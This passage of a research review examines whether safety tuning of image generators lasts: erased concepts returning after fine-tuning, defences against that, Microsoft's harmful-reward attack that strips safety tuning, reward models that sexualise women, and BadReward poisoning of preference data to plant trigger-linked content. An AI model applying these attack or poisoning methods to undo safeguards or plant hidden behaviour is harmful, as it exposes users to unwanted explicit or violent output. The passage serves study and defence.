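| MACE | 4.2%, 39.1% | 4.5%, 3.3% | 27.5%, 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1%, 0.4% | 2.3%, 3.0% | 64.9%, 67.0% |

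SDD has no result for unsafe content because using it to erase that content left the model unable to draw anything. The film character, Iron Man, returned in at most 37% of images, less often than the celebrities.

The results for UCE (unified concept editing) barely changed in any column. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without training the model, so that the model treats an erased name as a broader term, such as "a person" for a celebrity. But its stability on unsafe content means little, because 65% of the images were already unsafe before the fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, erased objects could appear in response to prompts for something else. For example, a model with cars erased might draw one when asked for an aeroplane. UCE, ESD, SDD and MACE all had this problem in at least one of the object tests.

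To study the causes, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a much simpler denoiser, a single matrix W that multiplies the noisy picture. Erasing a subject sets W to zero along certain directions. They prove that later training pushes W back along those directions whenever its updates overlap with them at all. The push has a size of at least

2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

where α is the weight of the original picture in the noisy one, 1 − α is the weight of the noise, and γ measures the overlap. The resulting change in W is at least this push divided by αλ + (1 − α), where λ is the largest variance of the new training pictures along the erased directions.

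If α is 0.75 and γ is only 0.01, the push is at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. W then changes by at least 0.06 if the new pictures vary a lot along the erased directions (λ = 2), and by at least 0.31 if they hardly vary there (λ = 0.1). So a small overlap can have a large effect if the new pictures are nearly uniform along those directions.

The proof applies only to this linear model, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether it extends to real generators. The proof also assumes that the erasure was complete. A subject in the linear model is just a set of directions, so the model can recover the subject without keeping any trace of its appearance.

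### Suppressed or removed

Photographs of other people don't reveal what an erased celebrity looks like. If the model could draw recognisable likenesses of erased celebrities again after training on such photographs, ESD must have suppressed the information about their faces without removing it. This argument is weaker for nudity, which a model might partly reconstruct from other pictures of people.

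*VisualErase* (2026) cites earlier attacks as further evidence of suppression. These attacks recovered erased subjects without using any text, and they worked because the erasure had mainly stopped the subject's name from producing its picture.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, measured how much of each subject deliberate retraining could recover. They erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with UCE, then tried two ways of bringing them back. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object, with the results of the two retraining methods separated by a comma:

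| Object | Original model | Erased with ESD | ESD after retraining | Erased with UCE | UCE after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.8% | 0% | 9.8%, 5.0% | 0% | 2.8%, 9.0% |
| Chain saw | 77.3% | 0% | 78.3%, 54.3% | 0% | 43.0%, 98.5% |
| Church | 77.0% | 4.8% | 74.5%, 40.5% | 25.0% | 76.0%, 78.5% |
| English springer | 89.3% | 0% | 89.8%, 82.3% | 1.5% | 53.0%, 75.5% |
| French horn | 99.8% | 0% | 100%, 76.5% | 2.5% | 99.3%, 81.0% |
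| Garbage truck | 78.8% | 0% | 77.8%, 41.0% | 11.0% | 36.8%, 88.0% |
| Gas pump | 65.8% | 0% | 80.0%, 36.8% | 3.0% | 31.5%, 27.5% |
| Golf ball | 93.3% | 0% | 95.3%, 33.8% | 68.5% | 90.5%, 15.0% |
| Parachute | 93.0% | 0% | 89.8%, 80.0% | 0.9% | 50.8%, 80.0% |
| Tench | 68.0% | 0% | 72.0%, 19.8% | 0% | 4.5%, 29.5% |
| Average | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7%, 47.0% | 11.2% | 48.8%, 58.3% |

Because this retraining targeted the erased object, it could teach the model new information as well as uncover what the model had retained. The gas pump, for instance, became more recognisable than in the original model. Recovery also varied by object. With UCE, the French horn came back almost completely, but the tench, a freshwater fish, reached less than half its original rate.

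Liu and Zhang found a similar pattern for five painters' styles. The average similarity between the pictures and a description of the style fell from 0.219 to 0.093 after ESD, and the first retraining method brought it back to 0.217. The second method raised it to 0.666, about three times the original level, which is hard to interpret as recovery of something the model already had.

Suppression explains why an erased subject can come back, but it doesn't predict which harmless training will bring it back. Liu and Zhang recovered much of what UCE had erased, yet in the MIT tests the celebrities and objects UCE had erased stayed almost entirely erased after harmless training. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasures last because it changes only the cross-attention layers. In their tests, training an adapter after UCE brought nothing back, and training all the weights brought back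 only a little.

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, found the reverse for UCE, which held up better after training all the weights than after training an adapter. For seven of the eleven safety methods they compared, counting ties, adapter training did the least damage. ESD was one of the seven, which fits the KAIST combination in which unsafe images did not increase. But the largest increase in the KAIST comparison also followed adapter training, on a model whose erasure was itself an adapter. The outcome therefore seems to depend on how the erasure and the later training interact.

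The comparison by Alam and colleagues also shows that a method can resist one threat and fail against another. AdvUnlearn, which trains a model to withstand prompts designed to get past safeguards, was among the least stable under harmless fine-tuning. RECE, which builds on UCE, was the most stable overall. Training on captions in languages other than English weakened nine of the eleven methods more than training on general English data did. After general training, FID improved for all eleven and the match between pictures and prompts worsened for none, so a developer who checked only these measures would think the fine-tuning had gone well.

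### Making the erasure last

A developer can try to make the safety tuning more durable before release, which requires nothing from the people who later fine-tune the model. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that leading safety methods largely failed after training on entirely harmless data. Their proposed method, ResAlign, models the later fine-tuning during safety tuning and searches for weights from which harmful behaviour is harder to recover.

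*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) adapts Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU), a method for image classifiers, to strengthen image generators that have already had a subject erased. The developer chooses subjects that look like the erased one, such as pearls, marbles and eggs for golf balls. The program runs their names through the model, records the activity in each layer, and finds the main directions in which it varies. It then trains the model a little further, usually to reinforce the erasure, and removes the part of each update that lies along those directions. For example, if an update is (3, 4) and the first axis is one of those directions, only (0, 4) remains.

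Aladawi and colleagues claim that PGU prevents later fine-tuning from undoing the erasure. The algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because it restricts only its own updates and the next person to train the model will use ordinary ones, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned erased models in ten stages, on subjects that became less and less like the erased one. They counted a subject as having returned when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score came close to the original model's. After ESD had changed the layers outside cross-attention, van Gogh's style returned at stage 6 and was recognised in up to 71.4% of images. With PGU, it peaked at 28.6%, just below the threshold. Golf balls returned at stage 1 without PGU and at stage 4 with it, and their peak fell from 75% to 40%. The choice of similar subjects also mattered,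 since golf balls returned at stage 2 when the researchers used other sports balls instead of objects that look like golf balls.

When ESD had changed only the cross-attention layers, golf balls returned at stage 4 with or without PGU, at every setting tested. PGU also didn't help when the erasure had failed. UCE left golf balls recognisable in 80% of images before any further training, much as Liu and Zhang had found, and fine-tuning raised this to 95% with or without PGU.

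Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defence that simulates hostile fine-tuning during training, had the opposite strengths to PGU. It kept golf balls from returning at any stage, but van Gogh's style came back at stage 7. Meta-Unlearning took about two hours, compared with six minutes for PGU. Aladawi and colleagues suggest using both when the erased subject is an object. They tested only this style and this object, both in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it is unclear whether PGU would keep nudity or violence from returning.

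## Microsoft's test of a harmful reward on safety-tuned Stable Diffusion

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft deliberately undid the safety tuning of an image generator. They took a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that had been safety-tuned with AlignGuard and fine-tuned it with a reward that increased with the harmfulness of the picture. They named the method after GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the group-comparison procedure in the blue-bowl example. Most of the paper is about language models, but this experiment directly tests a malicious reward on a safety-tuned image generator.

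The researchers also tested whether training on one kind of harm would bring back other kinds, and how many training prompts the attack needed. All the prompts in the main training run were sexual. The test prompts were sexual, violent or disturbing, and none had appeared in training. The model made one picture for each test prompt, and a classifier labeled each picture safe or harmful.

### The rise on sexual prompts

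Training on the full set of prompts raised the harmful-output rate on sexual prompts from 56% to nearly 90%. The researchers saw what they call qualitatively similar effects when they repeated the training with a small fraction of the training prompts.

The algorithm made a large difference. When the researchers kept the small set of prompts but switched to DDPO, the older method by Black and colleagues, the harmful-output rate rose only modestly. They suggest that comparing pictures within a group works well here because the scores are noisy and some prompts are much harder than others. *ForceForget* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the opposite direction, where plain DDPO with a reward for safe pictures needed many rounds of training to remove harmful content thoroughly. DDPO's poor result at Microsoft therefore probably reflects the weakness of DDPO more than the strength of AlignGuard,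 and a developer who tested a model only against DDPO could overestimate how durable its safety tuning was.

Picture quality barely changed. On 1,000 ordinary captions, the researchers found small differences in FID and CLIP score, some of them slight improvements. They limit this finding to the strength of the drift penalty they used, and a weaker penalty might have allowed more damage. The scores also don't measure whether the model's pictures for sexual prompts were coherent or matched the prompts.

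### A model that already failed on most sexual prompts

Before the attack began, the safety-tuned model produced harmful pictures for 56% of the sexual prompts, which is surprisingly high. Liu and colleagues, who developed AlignGuard, reported that it cut Stable Diffusion 2.1's harmful-output rate from 51% to 12% on their own test captions, and from 55% to 17% on a set of prompts written by people. Those figures don't contradict Microsoft's, because they average over several kinds of harm and come from different prompts and classifiers, but they show how much a model's apparent safety depends on the test.

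Microsoft's comparison is between the safety-tuned model before and after the attack, with no figure for ordinary Stable Diffusion 2.1. The closest available substitute comes from Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, who tested the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without concept erasure. The table shows their harmful-output rates for the same three kinds of content:

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sexual | Violent | Disturbing |
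|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 61% | 57% | 52% |
| ESD | 27% | 54% | 42% |
| UCE | 23% | 33% | 34% |
| MACE | 10% | 24% | 32% |

Microsoft's starting rate of 56% is much closer to the untuned model's 61% than to the rate for any of the erased models. The base models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AlignGuard gave little protection against these sexual prompts. If so, the attack had little safety tuning to undo. The final rate of nearly 90% is also well above 61%, so the reward probably made the model more sexually explicit than it had been before any safety tuning.

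The high starting rate also limits what the experiment can show about rare content. The rise from 56% to 90% took the model from about 1.3 harmful pictures for every safe one to nine, roughly a sevenfold increase. Under the ideal amplification formula, with a reward that is either 0 or 1, the same sevenfold increase would raise a rate of 12% to about 49%, and a rate of 0.1% to only 0.7%. Real training won't follow these numbers exactly, but Microsoft amplified something the model already did more than half the time. A model that almost never drew sexual content would be a much harder test.

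### Weak transfer to violence

On violent and disturbing prompts, the increases were smaller and less consistent. The language models in the same paper behaved very differently. After training on one fairly mild prompt, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B complied with 93% of harmful requests across 44 categories, up from 13%.

Russinovich and colleagues offer what they call a plausible explanation. A safety-tuned language model often still has the knowledge to answer a harmful request but has learned to refuse, so switching off the refusal exposes many kinds of harmful answer at once. An image generator may have learned some harmful subjects well and others poorly, and its safety tuning may also have partly suppressed its knowledge of those subjects. If the model can't draw something, removing its tendency to avoid it won't help, and it has to learn the missing visual concept.

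The researchers have some evidence for this explanation in language models. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, they found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing those directions cut the refusal rate on 42 test requests from 100% to 29%, so much of the refusal depended on something like a shared switch. They report no similar analysis of the image model.

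Even if some visual concepts were missing, it is unlikely that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had to learn violence from scratch. The untuned model in the table, an older version of Stable Diffusion, produced harmful pictures for 57% of violent prompts and 52% of disturbing ones, so it could already draw a good deal of both. AlignGuard could have damaged that ability in Stable Diffusion 2.1, or the model might never have learned some particular subjects.

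Safety training transferred between these categories much more strongly than the harmful reward did. AlignGuard's adapter for sexual content, trained without violent examples, had cut violent output by about half. The sexual reward did not bring much of the violence back, as it should have if the two categories simply shared the same features. One possible reason for the difference is that many harmful scenes become safe through the same kind of change, such as becoming calmer or blander. A harmful picture has to contain something specific, and a reward for sexual prompts gives the model little practice in drawing wounds or corpses.

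Measurement error could also make transfer look less consistent than it was. With 100 test prompts and one picture each, chance could easily move a measured rate near 50% by up to ten points in either direction. A rise from 56% to nearly 90% is too large for chance to explain, but a small change on violent prompts could be mostly noise. Image classifiers also tend to be less reliable on violence than on sexual content.

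A direct test would be to train the model on violent prompts with a reward for harmful pictures. If the rate of harmful pictures rose quickly, the model had probably kept the relevant visual concepts and the safety tuning had only suppressed them. A slow rise, or none, would support the view that the model has to learn those concepts. Russinovich and colleagues trained only on sexual prompts, so their results don't show how well a reward aimed at violence would work.

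### One classifier as reward and judge

The same classifier supplied the reward and judged the test pictures. If the training led to reward hacking, the test would have counted the classifier's mistakes as successes. Trainers can't easily do without learned scorers, because collecting human judgements during training is impractical, as *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) explains.

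If the classifier judged every picture correctly before the attack, 56 out of 100 were harmful. For classifier mistakes to explain the whole rise to 90, it would have to wrongly flag 34 of the 44 harmless pictures, or 77%, after the attack. A classifier would rarely do that badly on ordinary pictures, but it could here because the image generator had just been trained to get higher scores from this same classifier.

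Even without such training, classifiers make many mistakes. Li and colleagues measured a specially trained safety classifier with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful pictures that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are both 0.74, for example, F1 is also 0.74. The classifier then misses 26 of every 100 harmful pictures, and 26 of every 100 pictures it flags are harmless. In the test by Li and colleagues, F1 was 0.93 for sexual content, 0.79 for disturbing content and 0.74 for violence. The classifier had to name the right category of harm, so some of its errors were harmful pictures put in the wrong category. On three outside collections of pictures, where it only had to separate safe from unsafe, it scored between 0.68 and 0.70.

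Other classifiers lost even more accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. One scored 0.94 on the collection its own developers built, but only 0.50 and 0.18 on two others. Reward training also produces unfamiliar pictures, because it moves the generator away from the kinds of images the classifier was trained on. A classifier that does well on the safety-tuned model's pictures may therefore do worse on the attacked model's.

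The weak transfer is mild evidence that the model did not just learn to exploit the classifier's errors. If it had learned a general trick, such as adding a texture that the classifier mistakes for harm, the rates for violent and disturbing prompts would probably have risen sharply too. A trick that works only in sexual images remains possible. The paper's before-and-after examples from all three categories suggest that at least some of the change was real, but the researchers chose those examples, which also rely on the classifier's labels.

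So the reward probably made the model produce more sexual content, but the size of the increase is uncertain. A second classifier not used in the training could reduce that uncertainty, as could people reviewing a random sample of the pictures without knowing which model made them. Either check would require few resources compared with the training, and could also show whether the attacked model's pictures still made visual sense.

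### Controls and replications

Harmless fine-tuning can also bring suppressed content back, as it did in the KAIST experiments, so some of the rise might have come from fine-tuning of any kind. The researchers could have measured that part by repeating the training with a harmless reward, such as the amount of blue in the picture, and keeping everything else the same, but they report no such run. DDPO used the same harmful reward on the same small set of prompts but raised the rate only modestly, so training the model on those prompts isn't enough to produce the full effect. DDPO is an imperfect control, however, because it may also have changed the model less overall.

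Work on language models makes the broader result more believable. *Bait* (2026), which studies AI agents that carry out tasks, lists several concurrent attempts to break safety tuning with harmful rewards. According to its summary, all of them found that harmful rewards did more damage than fine-tuning on harmful examples. *Bait* explains that the model learns from its own outputs during reward training, so it can lose its safety tuning and keep its other abilities. Microsoft's stable quality scores fit that pattern. But transfer differed between Microsoft's own image and language models, so results from agents can't replace tests on image generators.

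The experiment used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old diffusion model, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated it on a current image generator or with violence as the target. Flow-GRPO makes the same kind of reward training possible on newer flow models, but the outcome is harder to predict because it would also depend on what content the new model had learned and how strong its safety tuning was.

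Li and colleagues found that generators differed widely in how often they produced harmful output, even without an attack. Averaged over six kinds of harm, the rate was 47% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 41% for version 2.1, 17% for SDXL and 40% for a version of Stable Diffusion 3, so newer models were not consistently safer. A reward attack on SDXL would start from a much lower average rate than one on Stable Diffusion 3, and applying Microsoft's result to either could be misleading.

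### Press accounts and the withheld code

On sexual prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 went from producing harmful content 56% of the time to nearly 90% after the larger training run. Some online accounts omit that both figures are for sexual prompts, so a reader could easily conclude that the model had become just as likely to produce violent images, which the experiment doesn't support. Some also attribute the figure of nearly 90% to the small training set. SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find* correctly ties the rise to sexual prompts.

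Microsoft may have contributed to the confusion in its blog post about the research, where it calls the image result consistent with its findings in language models and doesn't mention the weak transfer. A harmful reward weakened the safety tuning in both kinds of model, but the damage didn't spread equally far, which matters for judging the risk of violent images. Either way, Microsoft sensibly advises developers to test for safety again whenever they adapt a model, because later fine-tuning can change its safety tuning.

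Russinovich and colleagues withheld their code to reduce the risk of misuse, but they offer access on request for legitimate research. Withholding the code makes casual copying harder, although the general training algorithm was already public. It also makes the result harder to verify, because other researchers must get access or rebuild the experiment before they can judge the attacked model with a different classifier.

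## Reward models that sexualise women without anyone intending it

Microsoft's researchers deliberately chose a reward for harmful pictures, but developers could also make a generator more explicit by accident, with a reward meant to improve picture quality. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues at Princeton and Harvard audited several common reward models and found that some give higher scores to sexualised pictures, especially of women. The effect was strongest in PickScore.

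### How choices become a score

PickScore, ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) all learned from people's judgements of generated images. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the usual training loss for a pair of pictures:

−log σ(r(c, x₁) − r(c, x₂))

Here c is the prompt, x₁ the picture the person chose, x₂ the one they rejected, r the reward model's score, and σ the same function as in AlignGuard's loss. If the chosen picture scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore raises the scores of pictures with features that the chosen ones tend to share, whether or not those features have anything to do with quality.

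Suppose 60% of people pick the picture with a sunset when two pictures are otherwise equally good. The loss is lowest when a sunset adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the score. Under the ideal amplification formula with β = 0.2, this bonus raises the share of pictures with sunsets from 5% to 29%. With β = 0.1, the share reaches 75%. A slight preference among the people who supplied the data can therefore greatly change what the generator draws.

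PickScore learned from Pick-a-Pic, a web app where anonymous users typed their own prompts and clicked the image they preferred. ImageReward's annotators rated each image for fidelity, harmlessness and match with the prompt before ranking it. For the second version of HPS, a language model edited the prompts to improve them and remove bias, and annotators then ranked the images by quality and match with the prompt. Both ImageReward and HPS took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. *Stylebreeder* (2024) lists DiffusionDB among the datasets with a substantial amount of potentially explicit content, so Pick-a-Pic was not the only source with explicit prompts.

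### What the audit measured

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, a method that adjusts a generator's starting noise and leaves its weights unchanged. ReNO generates a picture, calculates how small changes to the noise would affect the reward, adjusts the noise to raise the reward, and repeats. They applied it to three generators that produce a picture in a single step. They requested nothing sexual in their prompts, only a full-length photo of a man or a woman, often specifying a race and an everyday activity such as riding a bike or holding a book.

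A classifier sorted each picture into one of four levels, from neutral to high, and the researchers counted anything above neutral as not safe for work. They also measured skin exposure, which is the area of bare skin below the face divided by the total area of skin, hair and clothing.

Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures the classifier flagged by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest increase for any pairing of reward and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α. To calculate these figures, the researchers gave each picture a 1 if the classifier flagged it and a 0 if not, then averaged the differences between the optimised and original pictures. A rise of 19 points would take the number of flagged pictures from 10 in 100 to 29, for example.

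PickScore also increased skin exposure 2.3 times as much for women as for men. ImageReward and a model that scores only a picture's beauty showed similar gender gaps in the flagged rate, but only with the generator SD-Turbo.

The 19 points include pictures at the classifier's mildest level above neutral, so they don't mean that 19% more pictures became pornographic. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may also react more strongly to women's bodies than to men's. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) had the same problem with Stable Diffusion's own safety checker and could not determine whether the generator or the checker was responsible. Comparing each picture with its own starting point corrects for a constant tendency to flag women, but not for a stronger reaction to the same amount of skin on a woman. The skin measurement, which doesn't rely on that classifier, showed a gap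 of similar size, so the classifier alone is unlikely to have produced the result.

Any optimisation might also disturb a picture. To check this, the researchers included a reward calculated from the picture's fine detail, which required no training data. PickScore raised both measures more than any other reward they tested, including this one.

### Evidence from fine-tuned weights

The audit did not change the generator, which would have drawn women as before if given new starting noise. The audit shows that PickScore gives high scores to sexualised pictures the generator could already make, but not how often a generator fine-tuned with PickScore would make them. ReNO optimises each picture separately, whereas fine-tuning has to find a single set of weights that works for all prompts, and often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. The effect of fine-tuning could be smaller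 than 19 points, or larger if training continued for long enough. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test fine-tuning because they had limited computing resources.

Other researchers have fine-tuned weights on the Pick-a-Pic choices and counted explicit pictures. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version tuned by Diffusion-DPO and one tuned by their own method, Diffusion-KTO, which learns from separate likes and dislikes instead of pairs. The table shows the share of pictures that a safety checker flagged:

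| Model | Pick-a-Pic prompts | HPS prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Tuned with Diffusion-DPO | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Tuned with Diffusion-KTO | 5.4% | 1.3% |

Diffusion-DPO produced about a third more flagged pictures than the original model on the Pick-a-Pic prompts. Li and colleagues call the increase marginal, which it is in percentage points. But those prompts cover all sorts of subjects, so the average could hide a larger change in pictures of women.

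Yang and colleagues made 200 images of women from three prompts and labelled them by hand. Fine-tuning on all of Pick-a-Pic raised the harmfulness of the images by at least 30% for every prompt. Their wording doesn't make clear whether this is a relative increase, which would be close to the Diffusion-DPO result in the table, or an increase of 30 percentage points, which would be far more serious. The researchers describe the prompts as neutral, although two prompts already called the subject attractive.

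Both studies found an effect in the same direction as the audit, but its size remains uncertain. They trained directly on people's choices, without a reward model, so neither shows what fine-tuning with PickScore itself would do.

### Attractive faces

People may favour certain pictures of women without meaning to. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. They did this even when asked to judge image fidelity, though the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. The participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have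 influenced the ratings.

The reward models have a similar bias. Mannering and colleagues edited portraits one trait at a time and measured the correlation between the strength of each edit and the score. For attractiveness, the correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore and 0.30 for ImageReward, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Attractiveness was not among the five traits most strongly correlated with CLIP's score. PickScore and HPS both started as CLIP models, so they probably acquired the bias from the preference data. ImageReward's instructions to annotators put less weight on personal taste, which may explain its lower correlation.

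Fine-tuning passed the bias on to generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew more attractive faces after training with HPSv2.1, and so did a small face generator after training with PickScore. The faces also became younger and more often female. The reward could override the prompt. When the researchers asked PixArt-α for an unattractive face and optimised the noise for HPSv2.1, the average attractiveness rating from an automatic predictor rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

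Mannering and colleagues did not measure explicit content. Attractiveness bias can't fully explain the Princeton and Harvard results, because HPSv2.1 had a slightly stronger bias than PickScore, yet PickScore sexualised pictures more than HPS did in the audit. The difference might come from the suggestive prompts in Pick-a-Pic, or from asking its users for a personal preference. Testing this would require training new reward models on the same pictures with different prompts or instructions.

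### Telling a careless reward from a malicious one

A rise in explicit pictures after reward fine-tuning is weak evidence of bad intent. Fine-tuning with PickScore could cause it whether the developer wanted better portraits or chose PickScore for its bias. Knowing which reward model was used doesn't reliably show intent either, because someone may have corrupted the preference data behind it.

The training prompts are more informative. Microsoft's were all sexual, whereas a developer who wants better pictures in general has good reason to use varied ones. An investigator who has only the finished model could fine-tune the same starting model with ordinary PickScore and varied prompts, then compare the two. If the suspect model produced far more explicit pictures, PickScore's known bias would be a poor explanation, although longer training or a weaker drift penalty could also increase the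 difference.

Researchers can be careless about explicit training data even when they know it is there. Li and colleagues knew that Pick-a-Pic contained explicit material and used HPS prompts in their user study to protect the participants. They still trained on Pick-a-Pic because it was large and allowed a fair comparison with earlier methods. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) made the same two choices. Leaderboards may add to the problem. In simulations based on their participants' rankings, Mannering and colleagues found that attractive AI-generated faces scored about 124 points higher than less attractive real ones on Elo, a rating system from chess, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

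A developer can audit a reward before training with it. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender and fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × race × gender

where a coefficient clearly different from zero means that the trait affects the score. The same test could use pictures of one person in more and less revealing clothes. The researchers also ran the optimisation backwards, to find noise that lowered the reward. Raising the HPS score turned 89% of non-White subjects into people whom a classifier labelled White, while lowering it mostly left them non-White. A reversal of this kind for sexualised content would help to separate the reward's own preference from side effects of optimisation.

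### Corrections tested so far

Yang and colleagues filtered the training data. They gave a preference pair higher priority if PickScore clearly separated the two pictures, if a language model judged the prompt clear and harmless, and if the prompt differed from the others. The language model's judgement mattered because choosing pairs by PickScore alone lowered the average prompt quality from 6.8 to 5.7 out of 10. After training on 5,000 filtered pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 made fewer harmful pictures than it had before any tuning. It also reached a higher PickScore than the version trained on all 850,000 unfiltered pairs, so a generator can do well on this reward without becoming more explicit. However, the two runs used different training settings, so the filter may not explain all of the improvement.

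Mannering and colleagues corrected the score instead, using

corrected score = S + β₀ × A + β₁

where S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness of the face. They chose β₀ and β₁ to make the corrected score reveal as little as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. Suppose two equally good portraits score 10.4 and 10.1 and have attractiveness values of 0.9 and 0.3. With β₀ = −0.5 and β₁ = 0, both end up at 9.95. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction cut the correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. This was a test of the scores, not of a generator trained on them. Training could still exploit mistakes in the attractiveness predictor, just as it can exploit a nudity detector.

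Developers can also reward safety directly, as in ShieldDiff. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) used a classifier of explicit images as the reward. For the ambiguous prompt "swimsuit", the original model mostly drew people wearing one, and the tuned model drew the garment laid flat. That picture is safer, but it would be a poor solution for someone who wanted a portrait. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) trains with a score for over-sexualisation and targets the problem region of a picture. Human judges rated other qualities as well as safety, to check that the correction had not made the rest of the picture worse.

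## Poisoned preference data in reward training

PickScore's bias came from honest choices, but someone could also introduce a bias on purpose. Data poisoning means adding misleading examples to data that someone else will train on, so the attacker needs no access to the generator's weights. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents BadReward, a method of poisoning preference pairs for image generators. A 2026 revision of the paper retests the method on newer models.

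Earlier studies had poisoned the preference data of language models. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the poisoned reward models ranked ordinary pairs about as accurately as clean reward models did, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the poisoning.

### Two paths from pairs to pictures

Poisoned pairs can affect the generator in two ways. In the first, the developer trains a reward model on the pairs and then uses its scores to tune the generator, for example with Flow-GRPO. Suppose the poisoned pairs train the reward model to add 0.5 to the score of any traffic accident picture that shows blood. Under the ideal amplification formula with β = 0.2, this bonus raises the share of accident pictures with blood from 5% to 39%.

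In the second case, the developer skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the pairs with Diffusion-DPO. This avoids the repeated rounds of scoring that can amplify a small bias, but the generator learns from the poisoned pictures themselves.

Poisoning a small share of the preference data can be enough because the attacker needs to affect only a few prompts. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs includes 220 about traffic accidents, and 200 of those are poisoned. If the rest of the dataset is clean, only 2% of all pairs are poisoned, but 91% of the accident pairs are.

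Poisoned pairs can look normal to a reviewer and still teach a reward model to favour something the reviewer never noticed, because the model scores pictures from numerical features that people can't see directly. Duan and colleagues tested this with 120 pairs, each shown to three people who didn't know which pictures were poisoned. By majority vote, the reviewers chose the attacker's preferred picture in 92% of pairs, and they flagged only one of the 120 poisoned pictures as suspicious. The attacker therefore doesn't have to control the votes. Duan and colleagues call this evidence direct but limited because the study was small.

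### Results on two generators

In the revised study, Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the preference pairs and tuned SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each training method. Each of their six goals linked an ordinary word in the prompt to something the user hadn't requested. Three automated judges then voted on whether each test picture contained it. The table shows how often it appeared:

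| Word in the prompt, added content | SDXL, clean | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | SDXL, Flow-GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, Diffusion-DPO | SD 3.5, Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, blood | 3% | 52% | 61% | 5% | 41% | 93% |
| Attractive, black skin | 2% | 88% | 52% | 2% | 88% | 68% |
| CEO, baldness | 5% | 54% | 63% | 9% | 92% | 65% |
| Fruit, strawberry | 9% | 79% | 86% | 6% | 97% | 90% |
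| Cat, anime style | 4% | 83% | 53% | 0% | 16% | 2% |
| Old, eyeglasses | 27% | 97% | 84% | 8% | 92% | 88% |

The highest success rate was 96.88%, for both eyeglasses on SDXL and strawberries on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The average over all 24 poisoned results was 70%. Blood was the only violent goal and none of the goals was sexual, so the 96.88% figure doesn't measure how well poisoning produces sexual or violent pictures.

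The blood result is still worrying because the attack overcame an existing preference against violence. Clean reward models tended to score accident pictures with blood lower than those without it, but poisoned ones scored the bloody picture higher more than 80% of the time. However, blood is a natural detail in an accident scene, and the experiment doesn't show whether poisoning could add violence to images whose prompts don't suggest it.

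The attack mostly failed to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw anime cats. The clean model drew none in 256 pictures, and Flow-GRPO raised the share to only 2%. Duan and colleagues suggest that the generator seldom made a picture that could earn the poisoned reward, the same obstacle that reward training in general faced with rare kites. Diffusion-DPO, which doesn't need the generator to make such a picture first, reached 16%. That is still far below the 83% it reached on SDXL, which could already draw some anime cats. For explicit content that a generator almost never draws, this failure is probably a better guide than the success with strawberries.

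The original 2025 experiments used older generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SD Turbo, with up to 3% poisoned data. On new prompts about accidents, 6% to 75% of SD Turbo's pictures showed blood, depending on which generator had supplied the attacker's images. The effect also spread to related words, such as "elderly" for "old", although the success rate fell by 7 to 22 percentage points. Ordinary users could therefore trigger the planted behaviour without knowing the attacker's exact word.

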